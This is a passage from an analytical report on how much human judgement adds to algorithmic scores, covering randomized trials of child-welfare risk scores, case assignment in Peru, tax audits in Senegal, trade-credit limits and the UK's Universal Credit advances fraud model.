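The teams investigated about the same share of families with the tool as without it. At each score, including high ones, the chance of an investigation was roughly the same whether or not the team could see the score.

A rough measure of human influence is the share of decisions that would change if the county dismissed the teams and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. If the teams' choices are unrelated to the score, the new rule would drop 21 of every 30 investigations and open 21 others, so about 42 decisions in 100 would change. In Dane County the figure was about 25 in 100.

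If the score helped, it must have done so by changing which children the teams chose to investigate at a given score. The earlier version of the paper gives some evidence of this. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.074 standard deviations lower when the score was available (interval from 0.150 lower to 0.002 higher). Since the office investigated none of these children, the difference suggests teams with the score were better at recognizing who was safe. Among children the teams did investigate, investigators found injuries on about 11% when the teams had the score and 6% when they didn't. The investigators didn't get the score themselves.

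Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's past and left them more time to consider what had changed. The teams' notes contained slightly more words about timing and family structure, but this is weak support because Grimon and Mills chose those categories after two automated methods had found no pattern in the notes.

### Estimating what the score would have done alone

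Comparing teams with and without the score shows what the score adds to the workers' decisions. Measuring directly what the workers add would require a third group in which the score decided alone, which the Dane County trial also lacked. The Colorado county couldn't include such a group, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids an investigation where the allegation wouldn't amount to abuse or neglect.

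Grimon and Mills instead estimated a best case for the score, using families whose scores had been hidden. They ranked the children by score and marked the top 30% for investigation, the same share the teams investigated. They then sorted the children by whether the team and this rule agreed. The example below applies this method to 1,000 children in an invented county, with hospital visits as the measure of harm.

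| Team's decision | In the top 300 by score? | Children | Visits observed | Visits assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Yes | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Don't investigate | No | 490 | 150 | 150 |
| Investigate | No | 210 | 100 | 100 |
| Don't investigate | Yes | 210 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 500 | 440 |

In the first two rows the rule makes the same decision as the team, so the observed outcomes stand. In the third row the rule would cancel an investigation that took place. Nobody knows what would have happened to those children, so Grimon and Mills assume in the rule's favour that they would have been no worse off. In the fourth row the rule would add an investigation, and its benefit is unknown too. They let it take a range of values, R, with a floor because a child can't have fewer than zero visits:

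assumed harm = the larger of (observed harm − R) and the lowest possible harm

In the example, R is one visit per child. Only 60 of the 210 children had any visits, so the investigations prevent 60 visits. If teams with the score had 430 visits per thousand children, they would do better than the rule even under these assumptions, which favor the rule. The rule might do better if an investigation could prevent two visits per child.

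With the real data, Grimon and Mills varied R from zero to four standard deviations of the harm index. They consider values below one realistic, since even children who went into foster care averaged less than half a standard deviation more harm than the rest. At those values, teams with the score did better than the best case for the score alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. At larger values, the two performed about equally.

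This part of the study bears on human contribution, and it is imprecise. When R is zero, the assumed outcomes are the observed outcomes of the hidden group, so the teams' advantage there repeats the trial's main result. But if the tool worked by sending investigators to the right children, investigations must do some good, so R can't be zero. The exercise also can't show that workers without the score contribute anything, because its assumptions guarantee that the rule does at least as well as they did. If some investigations harm children, cancelling them could help, so the best case isn't quite the best possible. The estimate does suggest that a county that already shows the score to its teams would gain little, and might lose, by making decisions from the score alone.

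A second exercise leads to a similar conclusion. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom the teams didn't investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With it, the teams investigated top-scoring children no more often, but harm among those they didn't investigate was 0.44 lower (p = 0.071). A rule requiring an investigation at a score of 20 might therefore have helped before the teams had the tool. Once they could see the scores, the rule would have increased investigations by 20% for a modest gain.

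The effect on who gets investigated is easier to estimate, because it depends only on the ranking. Using the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own. In all these comparisons, the model never received the caller's account, so some of what the workers add comes from having heard it. They might add less to a newer system that could read the report.

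### Northampton County, where decisions moved with the score

In another trial, supervisors did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Subsequent maltreatment referrals fell, and the score didn't detectably widen racial disparities.

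The two trials studied different decisions, which may explain much of the contrast. The Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate, which depends heavily on the allegation, and the score leaves that out. Law, money and staff also limited how many investigations they could open. The Northampton trial concerned how closely to scrutinize cases, and a high score there could lead to more services or a foster placement.

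The two studies also measured success differently. Baron and colleagues found fewer later referrals to the agency, whereas Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital visits and no significant change in referrals. Grimon and Mills consider referrals a noisy measure because they depend on who is around to report a family. A child who moves into foster care also lives among different adults, so a fall in referrals may partly reflect the move. The Colorado trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting even a 15% change in foster placements, so it can't rule out an effect like Northampton's.

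An office that tracked only how closely decisions follow the score would conclude that the Northampton tool mattered and the Colorado one didn't. If the hospital results hold up, the office would be wrong about Colorado. The Northampton comparison also doesn't show what supervisors add to the score.

### What workers said about the number

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how workers talked about such a score in a separate trial in Douglas County, Colorado. They analyzed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings covering 207 referrals, some handled by teams with access to the score and some by teams without it. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. Those with access discussed the case and reached a view before looking at the score.

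When the score matched their view, the social workers said so and never questioned it. They found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When the score was far from their view, they usually gave reasons to discount it. In one case they decided not to investigate despite a score of 19, because the concerns in the file were old and the office had already looked into them. In another, they thought the score was too high because it counted allegations against a biological parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight. Some of these were good reasons that the model could not take into account, but workers also guessed at how it weighted alcohol or a child's age without having learned how it worked.

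Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a worker who saw a score of 20 said she wasn't comfortable closing the matter, and the team alerted the colleagues already handling an open case on the child. In a third discussion, workers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision because of the score, so a team can feel pressure from a score that none of its members believe.

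Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the transcripts (p = 0.72). Eiermann and colleagues take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed workers' minds, but the test is weak because its interval is wide: a score ten points higher could cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or nearly double them. Decisions in the Colorado trial were also unrelated to scores, yet the tool seems to have helped there. The quotations are better evidence than the regression, though they come from the tool's first months and from workers who knew they were being filmed.

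The order of steps may partly explain the difference between the counties. In the unnamed county, teams heard the allegation, then the score, and then deliberated, so the score could affect what they talked about. In Douglas County, teams committed themselves before they saw the score.

### When hiding the score has to stop

If the tool protects children, the Colorado trial left about 2,300 of them without that protection. On the central estimate, this meant about 80 extra injury admissions. The usual reply is that nobody knew beforehand whether the tool would help. That was true. Some states had held back from such tools for fear of entrenching bias, and families in the hidden group got the office's ordinary service. (Whether officials may treat similar families differently by lot, and without asking them, is a separate question of consent and equal treatment.)

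The reply applies only to uncertainty that the office couldn't have resolved, so it doesn't justify hiding a score for years without analyzing the results. The office should name in advance the outcome that matters, the dates on which someone independent will check it, and how strong the evidence must be to end the trial. The outcome has to be one that people agree is good. Fewer injured children qualifies, but more foster placements, as in Northampton, may not. By that standard, the Colorado county could have defended hiding scores for longer, since the evidence for a benefit is still borderline. Instead, it gave the tool to every team when the trial ended in March 2022, before the hospital records for the study were complete.

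Evidence of a benefit can also go out of date. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, seeing the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, but this effect faded after the early months. The study was a natural experiment and measured decisions, not harm. Still, if a tool's influence fades, its benefit may fade too, and a new trial could be justified after a few years or a major update.

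Permanently withholding scores for a small group is harder to defend here than in a bail court. If the Colorado county hid the score for 5% of newly reported children, about 165 a year, and the trial's central estimate is right, there would be five or six more injury admissions a year. The interval around a year's estimate would extend about 100 injuries per 1,000 children in either direction, three times the effect the county was trying to detect.

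Once the score has been shown to help, Douglas County's procedure offers a way to track its influence without withholding it from any family. A team can record a provisional decision, look at the score and then decide, which lets the office count how often the score changes a decision. The count may be too low, because people dislike reversing a view they have just stated. It also misses the influence of earlier scores on provisional decisions, and some workers in Douglas County already made a game of guessing the score before they saw it.

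## Environmental enforcement, tax audits and trade credit: switching human discretion on and off

The trials in Dane County and Colorado could only estimate what people added to the score, because people made every decision in both. An organization can measure this directly by reversing the design. It keeps the software running on every case and lets chance decide where people may use their discretion. If the two groups of cases are otherwise alike, then

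human contribution = average result with discretion − average result without it

where a higher result is better.

This design also avoids much of the selective labels problem, because an office that randomizes discretion can compare each group's total results, such as cases closed or tax recovered, without grading individual decisions. But the measured value of discretion depends on the rule that replaces the person, so even a mediocre manager will seem valuable if the rule is poor.

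An environmental agency in Peru, the tax administration of Senegal and a credit-scoring company in the United States have each run roughly this kind of experiment. They did so to evaluate a tool or a new feature, not to track human influence over time.

### Who gets which case in Peru

Peru's Agency for Environmental Evaluation and Enforcement, OEFA, penalizes firms that break environmental rules. Once inspectors report a suspected violation, a legal analyst drafts the charges, then a report on whether the firm is responsible, and then the final decision with any fine. The agency must finish within nine months of the charges, or up to twelve with an extension. If it runs out of time, it must drop the case.

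Team leaders ("managers" in the research) traditionally assigned cases to analysts. Workloads were often uneven, and in 2023 the agency had a large backlog. It hired dozens of temporary analysts for the second half of the year and developed an algorithm to assign the work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that compared assignment by the algorithm with assignment by managers. The preregistered hypothesis was that more cases would be finished on time under the algorithm.

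The algorithm made a list of cases for every analyst. OEFA then erased the lists of a randomly chosen group of analysts and asked the managers to redistribute those cases within the group as they saw fit. The other analysts kept the algorithm's lists. Both groups' cases therefore came from the same pool. The final sample had 1,405 cases, with 39 analysts working from managers' lists and 56 from the algorithm's.

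The experiment separately randomized whether a case came with suggested completion dates, which the algorithm calculated and analysts could ignore. The dates appeared on 35% of the cases that managers assigned. Of the analysts with algorithmic lists, 34 saw dates on all their cases and 22 saw them on half.

By the end of 2023, analysts had finished 44% of the cases assigned by managers and 38% of those assigned by the algorithm. The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between sectors, cases and analysts, with intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

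| Effect on cases finished by 31 December 2023 | Percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's list instead of a manager's | −5.0 (−10.1 to +0.1) |
| Suggested dates, all cases | +4.4 (−0.3 to +9.1) |
| Suggested dates, same analyst, manager's list | +5.3 (−0.6 to +11.2) |
| Suggested dates, same analyst, algorithm's list | +0.5 (−9.7 to +10.7) |

The algorithm probably reduced timely completion, but the evidence is borderline. Ferreira and Cermeño León also randomly reshuffled the labels "manager" and "algorithm" among the analysts 1,000 times, and about 7% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least this large. Without the adjustments for case and analyst characteristics, the estimate is similar, at 4.3 points, but the interval is nearly twice as wide.

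Two features of the experiment may have made the managers look better than they normally would. They had fewer analysts to place than usual, so they could give each one more thought. The agency also cancelled nine lists before work began, seven of them from the managers' group. If those lists would have gone slowly, removing them improved the managers' results. The remaining groups were similar on recorded characteristics, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

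The suggested dates may have changed which cases analysts worked on first more than how many they finished. The paper suggests that dates work best alongside human discretion, because their effect appears only on managers' lists, but the estimates in the last two rows of the table are too imprecise to show a difference. Analysts whose managers gave them more dated cases finished more work overall, but the managers chose who got those cases and may have picked faster analysts. On algorithmic lists, chance decided whether half or all of the cases had dates, and the higher share made no detectable difference to how much work analysts finished.

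Neither intervention detectably changed fines or appeals. Only cases that got far enough in the process have these outcomes, so a modest change in quality could have gone unnoticed.

### What the managers knew

The managers seem to have done better because they gave complex cases to analysts with more experience in legal analysis. OEFA had classified each case as complex or not before the experiment. On the managers' lists, cases given to analysts with above-median legal experience were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases, compared with 3 points on the algorithm's lists. When the two methods are compared directly, the estimated difference is 11 points, with an interval from about 1 to 22.

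Complex cases also accounted for most of the loss. Analysts were about 9.5 percentage points less likely to finish a complex case on time if the algorithm had assigned it, but under 1 point less likely for a simpler case. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the algorithm lowered output by breaking the match between complex cases and experienced analysts. The difference between complex and simple cases is only borderline significant, and it shrinks with slightly different controls.

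A rough calculation suggests that experience alone can't explain a loss this large. If experienced analysts handle half the cases, then for every 100 cases of all kinds, the algorithm moved about 3 complex ones from experienced analysts to the others and about 3 simpler ones the other way. Suppose experience raises the chance of finishing a complex case by 30 percentage points and a simpler one by 10. Each swap then reduces the expected number of finished cases by 0.2, and three swaps reduce it by 0.6. The estimated loss on complex cases was about 4.5 per 100 cases of all kinds. Even if experienced analysts finished every complex case and the others finished none, the swaps would explain a loss of only about 3.

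The true loss may be smaller than the estimate, or the managers may have been matching on things that the records don't contain. They worked with the analysts every day and knew something about who wrote well, who knew the rulings in a sector and who was reliable near a deadline. Ferreira and Cermeño León favour the second explanation, which is plausible. But nobody wrote down what the managers knew, so the experiment shows the effect of removing their judgement more clearly than what that judgement was based on.

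Taken at face value, the result means that analysts finished about 5 fewer cases on time in every 100, or one in nine of those they would otherwise have finished. This is useful to any office considering random routing, because it gives an estimate of how much is lost by ignoring what managers know.

### How automated assignment differs from random routing

OEFA's optimization algorithm assigned cases to analysts largely at random. It sorted the cases by sector and urgency, shuffled each group at random and divided them as evenly as possible among the sector's analysts. For each analyst, it then selected the most valuable set of cases that would fit into the available time (a knapsack problem) and worked out a schedule. The program repeated this process 100 times, and the agency used the version in which the most cases were due to finish by the end of the year.

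The expected duration of a case depended on its sector and complexity, not on who would handle it. The algorithm couldn't have matched cases to skill well anyway, because the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program. The experiment therefore gives a fair idea of what happens when an office assigns cases within a sector by chance rather than by skill.

Random routing chooses only among people with the skills a case needs, so it would preserve the broad match between difficulty and experience but lose some of the managers' finer knowledge. An office can also limit that loss by capping the probability of any one match, as some scientific conferences do with reviewers.

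Analyzing randomly routed cases also requires knowing how likely each case was to reach each reviewer. Keeping the best of 100 shuffles makes some pairings more likely than others, so an analysis that treated them all as equally likely could give wrong results. The agency could still use the data if it estimated the probabilities by running the program many more times.

Besides changing the matching, the algorithm evened out workloads. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no sign that the algorithm's effect depended on how unequal the workloads in a team were, so evening them out probably explains little of the loss. They compared two ways of assigning work but didn't examine how much decisions on similar cases depended on which analyst handled them, which random routing is meant to show.

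### Who gets audited in Senegal

Tax inspectors in Senegal had discretion over which firms to audit. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) write in their trial registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, that inspectors may know things about local firms that no database contains, but that discretion also allows them to discriminate.

In the resulting experiment, inspectors selected half of the country's annual audit programme, and an algorithm that gave each firm a risk score selected the other half. In a desk audit, inspectors check a firm's filings from the office. The algorithm picked 284 firms for desk audits, the inspectors picked 263, both picked another 33, and another 199 were picked at random, according to slides from a research programme on economic development and institutions (EDI, 2018). The work involved 52 inspectors in seven tax centres.

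If the inspectors and the algorithm chose freely from the same firms, the inspectors also picked only about one in ten of the algorithm's picks. Replacing the inspectors with the algorithm would then have changed about nine in ten of the firms selected. The inspectors' influence was therefore very large by the crude measure. The randomly chosen firms could also show how common evasion is among firms that nobody suspects, and random checks of benefit claims can do the same for fraud and error.

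The inspectors appear to have chosen better than the algorithm, but the estimates of how much better have changed a lot. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (2022), Bachas, Brockmeyer, Ferreira and Sarr reported that inspectors chose larger firms, which had about the same rate of evasion but larger fines. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer, under the same title, reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion. The September 2025 version, retitled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reported that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' did. By early 2026, Bachas and colleagues had revised this to 47%.

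Such large revisions are a reason to be careful with the latest figure too. A few big firms can account for much of the evasion in a small set of audits, so the average can change sharply with how researchers treat those firms. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure in its main part. Their check makes a coding error less likely, but it doesn't show that 47% summarizes the data better than 89%.

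The finding about whether audits took place has changed less between versions. In the current version, the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to happen, compared with 18 in the previous one. In a review of AI in taxation, IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth, calls implementation the main bottleneck in Senegal and reports that firms rated the algorithm's audits less favourably than the inspectors'.

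The inspectors had to carry out the algorithm's audits as well as their own. This makes it hard to separate good selection from willing execution, since

evasion found per selected firm = chance that the audit happens × evasion found when it does

Suppose inspectors carry out 60% of the audits they chose and 43% of those the algorithm chose. Even if both lists are equally good, the algorithm's list will uncover 28% less evasion per selected firm. The inspectors would then seem to be better judges of risk, when they were only more willing to audit the firms they had chosen. But inspectors may also skip a firm on the algorithm's list because they know that it has closed or keeps no records worth examining.

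According to the 2024 abstract, the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff, so each one was cheaper. The current version nevertheless reports that they were less cost-effective. An audit that detects 47% less evasion is better value only if it costs less than 53% as much, and the savings evidently weren't that large. A tax office would also have to consider what inspectors do with the time they save.

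### Property tax in Dakar

Another experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied how officials estimate property values for tax. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes the design. In 48 randomly chosen neighbourhoods of the Dakar region, officials set values at their own discretion. In another 48, they recorded 18 visible features of each property, such as its balcony or type of fence, and an algorithm calculated the value from these, the location and the built area. The researchers also calculated values from location and built area alone, with no input from the officials.

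Removing the officials' discretion made the valuations more accurate, and the rule that used no input from them did better than the one that relied on their records. Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the officials' poor performance to limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. They also found that taxpayers didn't mind an algorithm's decision as long as the tax bill was the same.

The two tasks differ in where the useful information is. Location and built area tell you a lot about what a house is worth, and satellite images show both. A firm that evades tax tries to keep the evidence out of its returns, so an inspector who knows the firm may have an advantage over an algorithm that relies on those returns. Whether discretion helps may therefore depend less on an official's general experience or rank than on whether the official knows something relevant that is missing from the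 data.

### An adjustable credit limit

A manufacturer that delivers goods and lets the customer pay a month or two later is in effect making a loan, known as trade credit. Many suppliers rely on outside companies to score their customers' ability to pay. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019; published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2020) describes an experiment with one of these companies, Credit2B. Its model, a neural network introduced in 2017, predicted whether a customer would pay on time. It turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit.

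The experiment covered 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. On 30 November 2018, about half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider on the screen that showed each customer's recommended limit. They could move it towards "Conservative" to lower the limit or towards "Aggressive" to raise it. The other lenders continued to see a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The experiment compared more discretion with less, because lenders without the slider could also depart from the model's recommended limits. Before the experiment, the amounts lent by both groups differed from those limits by about 51% on average. But many lenders had to attach a credit report to each approval, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. The slider changed the limit in the report itself, which made a departure easier to approve. After its release, the average gap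 between loans and the model's recommendations grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider.

The lenders with the slider didn't detectably lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved some credit away from the safest customers. Their loans then performed better over the next two months:

- **Late payment.** The share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the other group, with an interval from 5% to 21%. The paper calls this "default", but it includes customers who were only days late.
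- **Credit scores.** Their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2.8 more points out of 100, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.6.
- **Orders.** The paper reports 68% more growth in sales orders. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which the estimate actually means that orders roughly doubled relative to the other group. The interval runs from 4% to about 270%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

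Payment improved mainly among private firms with no social media accounts, where late payment fell by 18% more. Costello and colleagues found no clear difference for private firms with accounts or for listed firms. They infer that lenders contribute most when little public information about a borrower is available. Lenders had also written notes on 18% of the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model, and on 6% of the rest. One note recorded a rumour that a customer had lost its largest client. In another, a customer's employee admitted that the firm often asked him to delay cashing his pay cheque, but promised that it would eventually pay.

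Lenders also seem to have used their discretion to win business. Among customers with many suppliers to choose from, late payment rose by 25% more in the group with the slider, though this estimate is only borderline significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders accepted more risk in return for more orders. The model predicted only payment, so a lender might have been right to depart from it even where late payment rose.

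The results for contested and uncontested customers are hard to reconcile with the overall result. Late payment fell by 13% more overall, but by only 5% more among uncontested customers, and it rose among contested ones. An overall average should normally lie between the averages of its two parts. The Experian scores have the same problem, and the paper doesn't explain it. Costello and colleagues also didn't register their comparisons in advance, so the findings about particular types of borrower are better treated as hypotheses to test.

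This is an early result on an older model, with only two months of follow-up. The model predicted payment from trade records, financial statements and similar data, and probably couldn't use what a lender had heard on the phone. A current language model can read a lender's notes, so some of the lenders' advantage might disappear if they shared those notes with it, though they would still have to make the phone calls.

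Other studies of lending suggest that the value of discretion varies with the loan and the lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 car-loan applications that went at random to human or automated underwriting. The automated loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, and the advantage came mainly from the more complex loans. In Peru, by contrast, human judgement seemed to matter most in complex cases. Complexity may favour human judgement only when the person has relevant knowledge, rather than just more figures to weigh.

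Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers at a Chinese company added more to profits when they used soft information (meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to record in a database) and less when their own incentives or errors of judgement interfered. According to slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made the company's decisions until 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them with AI recommendations. Because the company used each method in a different period, changes in the economy or in its customers could affect any comparison between the methods.

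### Information, effort and matching

None of the three main experiments removed people from the process altogether, and each meant something different by having no human discretion.

| | With discretion | Without it, or with less | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Managers assigned cases to analysts | An algorithm dealt out the cases | Analysts handled every case |
| Senegal | Inspectors chose firms to audit | A risk score chose the firms | Inspectors carried out the audits, or didn't |
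| Trade credit | Lenders could adjust the model's limit on screen | The limit on screen was fixed | Lenders decided how much to lend |

In Peru, the managers probably helped by matching cases to analysts. This depended more on knowing which analysts could write up a case by December than on knowing whether a mining company had polluted a river. Differences in effort are unlikely to explain the result, because analysts did the legal work in both groups, and those with algorithmic lists started their cases no later than the others. An algorithm with better records on the analysts might recover some of the loss.

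The lenders' contribution probably came from information about their customers, though extra effort is harder to rule out. Credit2B encouraged the lenders with the slider to use what they knew, sending them an email, offering them a webinar and putting a banner on their home page. This may have led some to look more closely at accounts they would otherwise have approved without much thought. Costello and colleagues asked lenders whether staffing or incentives had changed and heard that they hadn't, but only seven replied.

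Extra effort of this kind can improve decisions. In a field experiment that Tian Lu of Arizona State University described to ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. If the slider had a similar effect, a reminder to think might have produced some of the same benefit without changing what lenders could do.

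The Senegal results don't separate the effect of what inspectors knew from the effect of how hard they worked, because the same inspectors selected half of the firms and then decided how hard to pursue all of them. The tax administration could separate the two by having inspectors at one centre choose firms for inspectors at another to audit, and mixing the algorithm's choices into the same list without labels. If the inspectors' choices still produced more than the algorithm's, the reason would have to be something they knew about the firms. If the gap disappeared, inspectors might have been working harder on their own choices, or whoever chose a firm might also have known where to look once the audit began.

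## Benefit and visa offices: random cases in the human review queue

Employees of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide requests for advances on Universal Credit without knowing which were chosen by an algorithm and which were chosen at random. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. A new claimant who can't wait for the first regular payment can borrow up to its estimated amount. In the year to March 2025, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

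According to an internal DWP data protection assessment, a caseworker met every applicant face to face before Covid-19, and fraud jumped when the pandemic stopped the meetings. Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has scored requests for signs of fraud. DWP now pays most advances automatically, but employees review the requests that the model flags as high risk and a random sample of the rest.

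That makes the queue a form of audit holdout, except that the reviewers are DWP's ordinary staff, not independent auditors. DWP uses the random cases to guard against confirmation bias and to look for fraud that the model misses, not to track human influence. But the cases can still show how people would handle requests they normally never see.

### How a request reaches an employee

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, describes a control group that combines a random sample of low-risk requests "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. DWP found that employees rejected flagged requests in general 2.9 times as often as requests in the control group.

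"In equal proportions" can't mean a simple half-and-half mixture. If employees reject a share h of high-risk requests and a share l of low-risk ones, the rejection rate in such a mixture is (h + l)/2, and the comparison gives

h ÷ ((h + l)/2) = 2h/(h + l)

Apart from chance variation, this can't exceed 2, even if employees never reject a low-risk request. DWP may mean that it samples the same percentage of each kind of request, which would give the control group the same mix as all requests. Or it may weight the two halves afterwards to match that mix. The calculations below assume it does one or the other.

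DWP doesn't publish the size of the control group. In its public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025), it withholds the scale of use under a legal exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. Outsiders therefore can't tell how precise the 2.9 figure is. The 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 5.2 if employees had rejected 10 of 100 control requests, and from about 2.4 to 3.5 if they had rejected 100 of 1,000.

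DWP holds the money until an employee has decided. The median payment time was the same day for requests that no fraud control had stopped, and one day later for high-risk requests that an employee approved. These medians show little about how long the slowest cases took, and DWP gives no separate figure for the control group. Low-risk requests in the queue presumably wait about as long as flagged ones, because paying them at once could reveal to the employee which requests were low-risk.

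### What "three times" means

DWP describes the model as "around 3 times more effective" than random selection. Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that employees had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If the ratio of 2.9 held throughout, reviewing the same number of random requests would have produced about 2,400 rejections, so targeting added about 4,600.

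The ratio doesn't show how much the model misses. That depends on p, the share of requests it flags:

share of rejectable requests that the model flags = 2.9 × p

Here a rejectable request is one that an employee would turn down after reviewing it. A model that flags 1% of requests would catch only about 3% of the rejectable ones, although that is almost three times as many as random flagging would catch.

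DWP doesn't publish p either. The table covers three possible values, using 2,300 rejections a year and about a million scored requests. The figure of a million comes from *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a press release by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

| Requests flagged (assumed) | Flagged requests rejected | Control requests rejected | Rejections if employees saw every request | Share of these that the model flags |
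|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 8% | 79,000 | 3% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 16,000 | 15% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 7,900 | 29% |

In all three rows, the model keeps most of the requests that an employee would reject from reaching one. DWP's other fraud controls stop some of these requests, so fewer get through than the table implies. Replacing automatic payment with human review would change tens of thousands of decisions a year in the first row, but under 6,000 in the last. DWP must already have the figures to tell which row is closest to the real numbers.

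The employees' influence over flagged requests also depends on the missing number. If DWP dismissed the employees and refused every flagged request, the decision would change for each one they now approve. These make up 77% of flagged requests in the first row and almost 98% in the last.

Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent. It infers the amount of fraud from wider fraud statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. He didn't explain why the control group can't provide a better estimate. The group may be too small, or DWP may not think a single employee's decision is reliable enough to measure fraud.

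### Reviewers who can't see the flag

DWP doesn't give employees a risk rating or tell them that the model referred the request. They reject flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the control group, and deference to a visible score can't explain this difference. If employees could see the flag, some might defer to it, which would make the model seem more accurate than it was.

Every request in the queue is part of a silent run, in that the employee doesn't see the model's rating. The model still has a large effect on the outcome because it selects most of the requests in the queue, but it can affect how an employee reads a particular file only through what the employee can guess.

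Employees may be able to guess which requests were flagged as high-risk. DWP says it sends them "a blend" of high-risk and control requests but doesn't give the proportions. If 95 of every 100 were high-risk, an employee could treat every request as suspect and usually be right that it had been flagged. This suspicion would apply to both groups, so it wouldn't by itself create a gap between them, but it could lead to more wrongful refusals in both. Employees who have handled hundreds of referrals may also learn to recognize a typical high-risk request, much as the judge in Dane County could have learned to estimate a hidden score.

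DWP never shows reviewers the flag, so it also can't use its data to measure how much seeing the flag would change their decisions. An office that shows its reviewers why a case reached them could measure this by withholding the reason in randomly chosen cases.

### A rejected request isn't always a fraudulent one

In the fairness assessment, DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the payment. DWP therefore measures the model's errors using the decisions of the employees who are meant to catch them.

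Mistaken rejections can make the model look worse than it is. Suppose 20% of flagged requests and 5% of control requests are fraudulent, and employees reject all the fraudulent requests plus 5% of the genuine ones. They would reject 24% of the flagged requests and just under 10% of the control requests. The model would be four times as good as chance at finding fraud, but the reported ratio would be about 2.5.

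Shared mistakes can have the opposite effect. DWP trained the model on older claims that fraud investigators had classified as fraudulent or not. Suppose those investigators tended to see fraud in an innocent pattern, such as several new claims from one hostel, and today's employees do too. The model will flag such claims, employees will reject them, and each rejection will count as a success. Hiding the flag would not prevent this, because the employees would make the same mistake from the file alone.

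DWP could test for this by giving a random share of requests to a second employee who doesn't know the first one's decision. That would show how consistent employees are, though two people can make the same mistake. DWP could also follow the main benefit claim, which can continue after an advance is refused. If DWP later accepted the claim on the same facts, the refusal was probably wrong. The fairness assessment gives no results from either check.

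### Which claimants the model flags

DWP compared how often the model flagged requests from different groups, and how often employees then rejected those flagged requests. A value of 2 in the first column of numbers below means the model flagged the group's requests twice as often as the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Rejected once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
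| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 comes from a very small and unusual group, since people over 66 can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying, because the model flagged them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but employees rejected their flagged requests little more than half as often.

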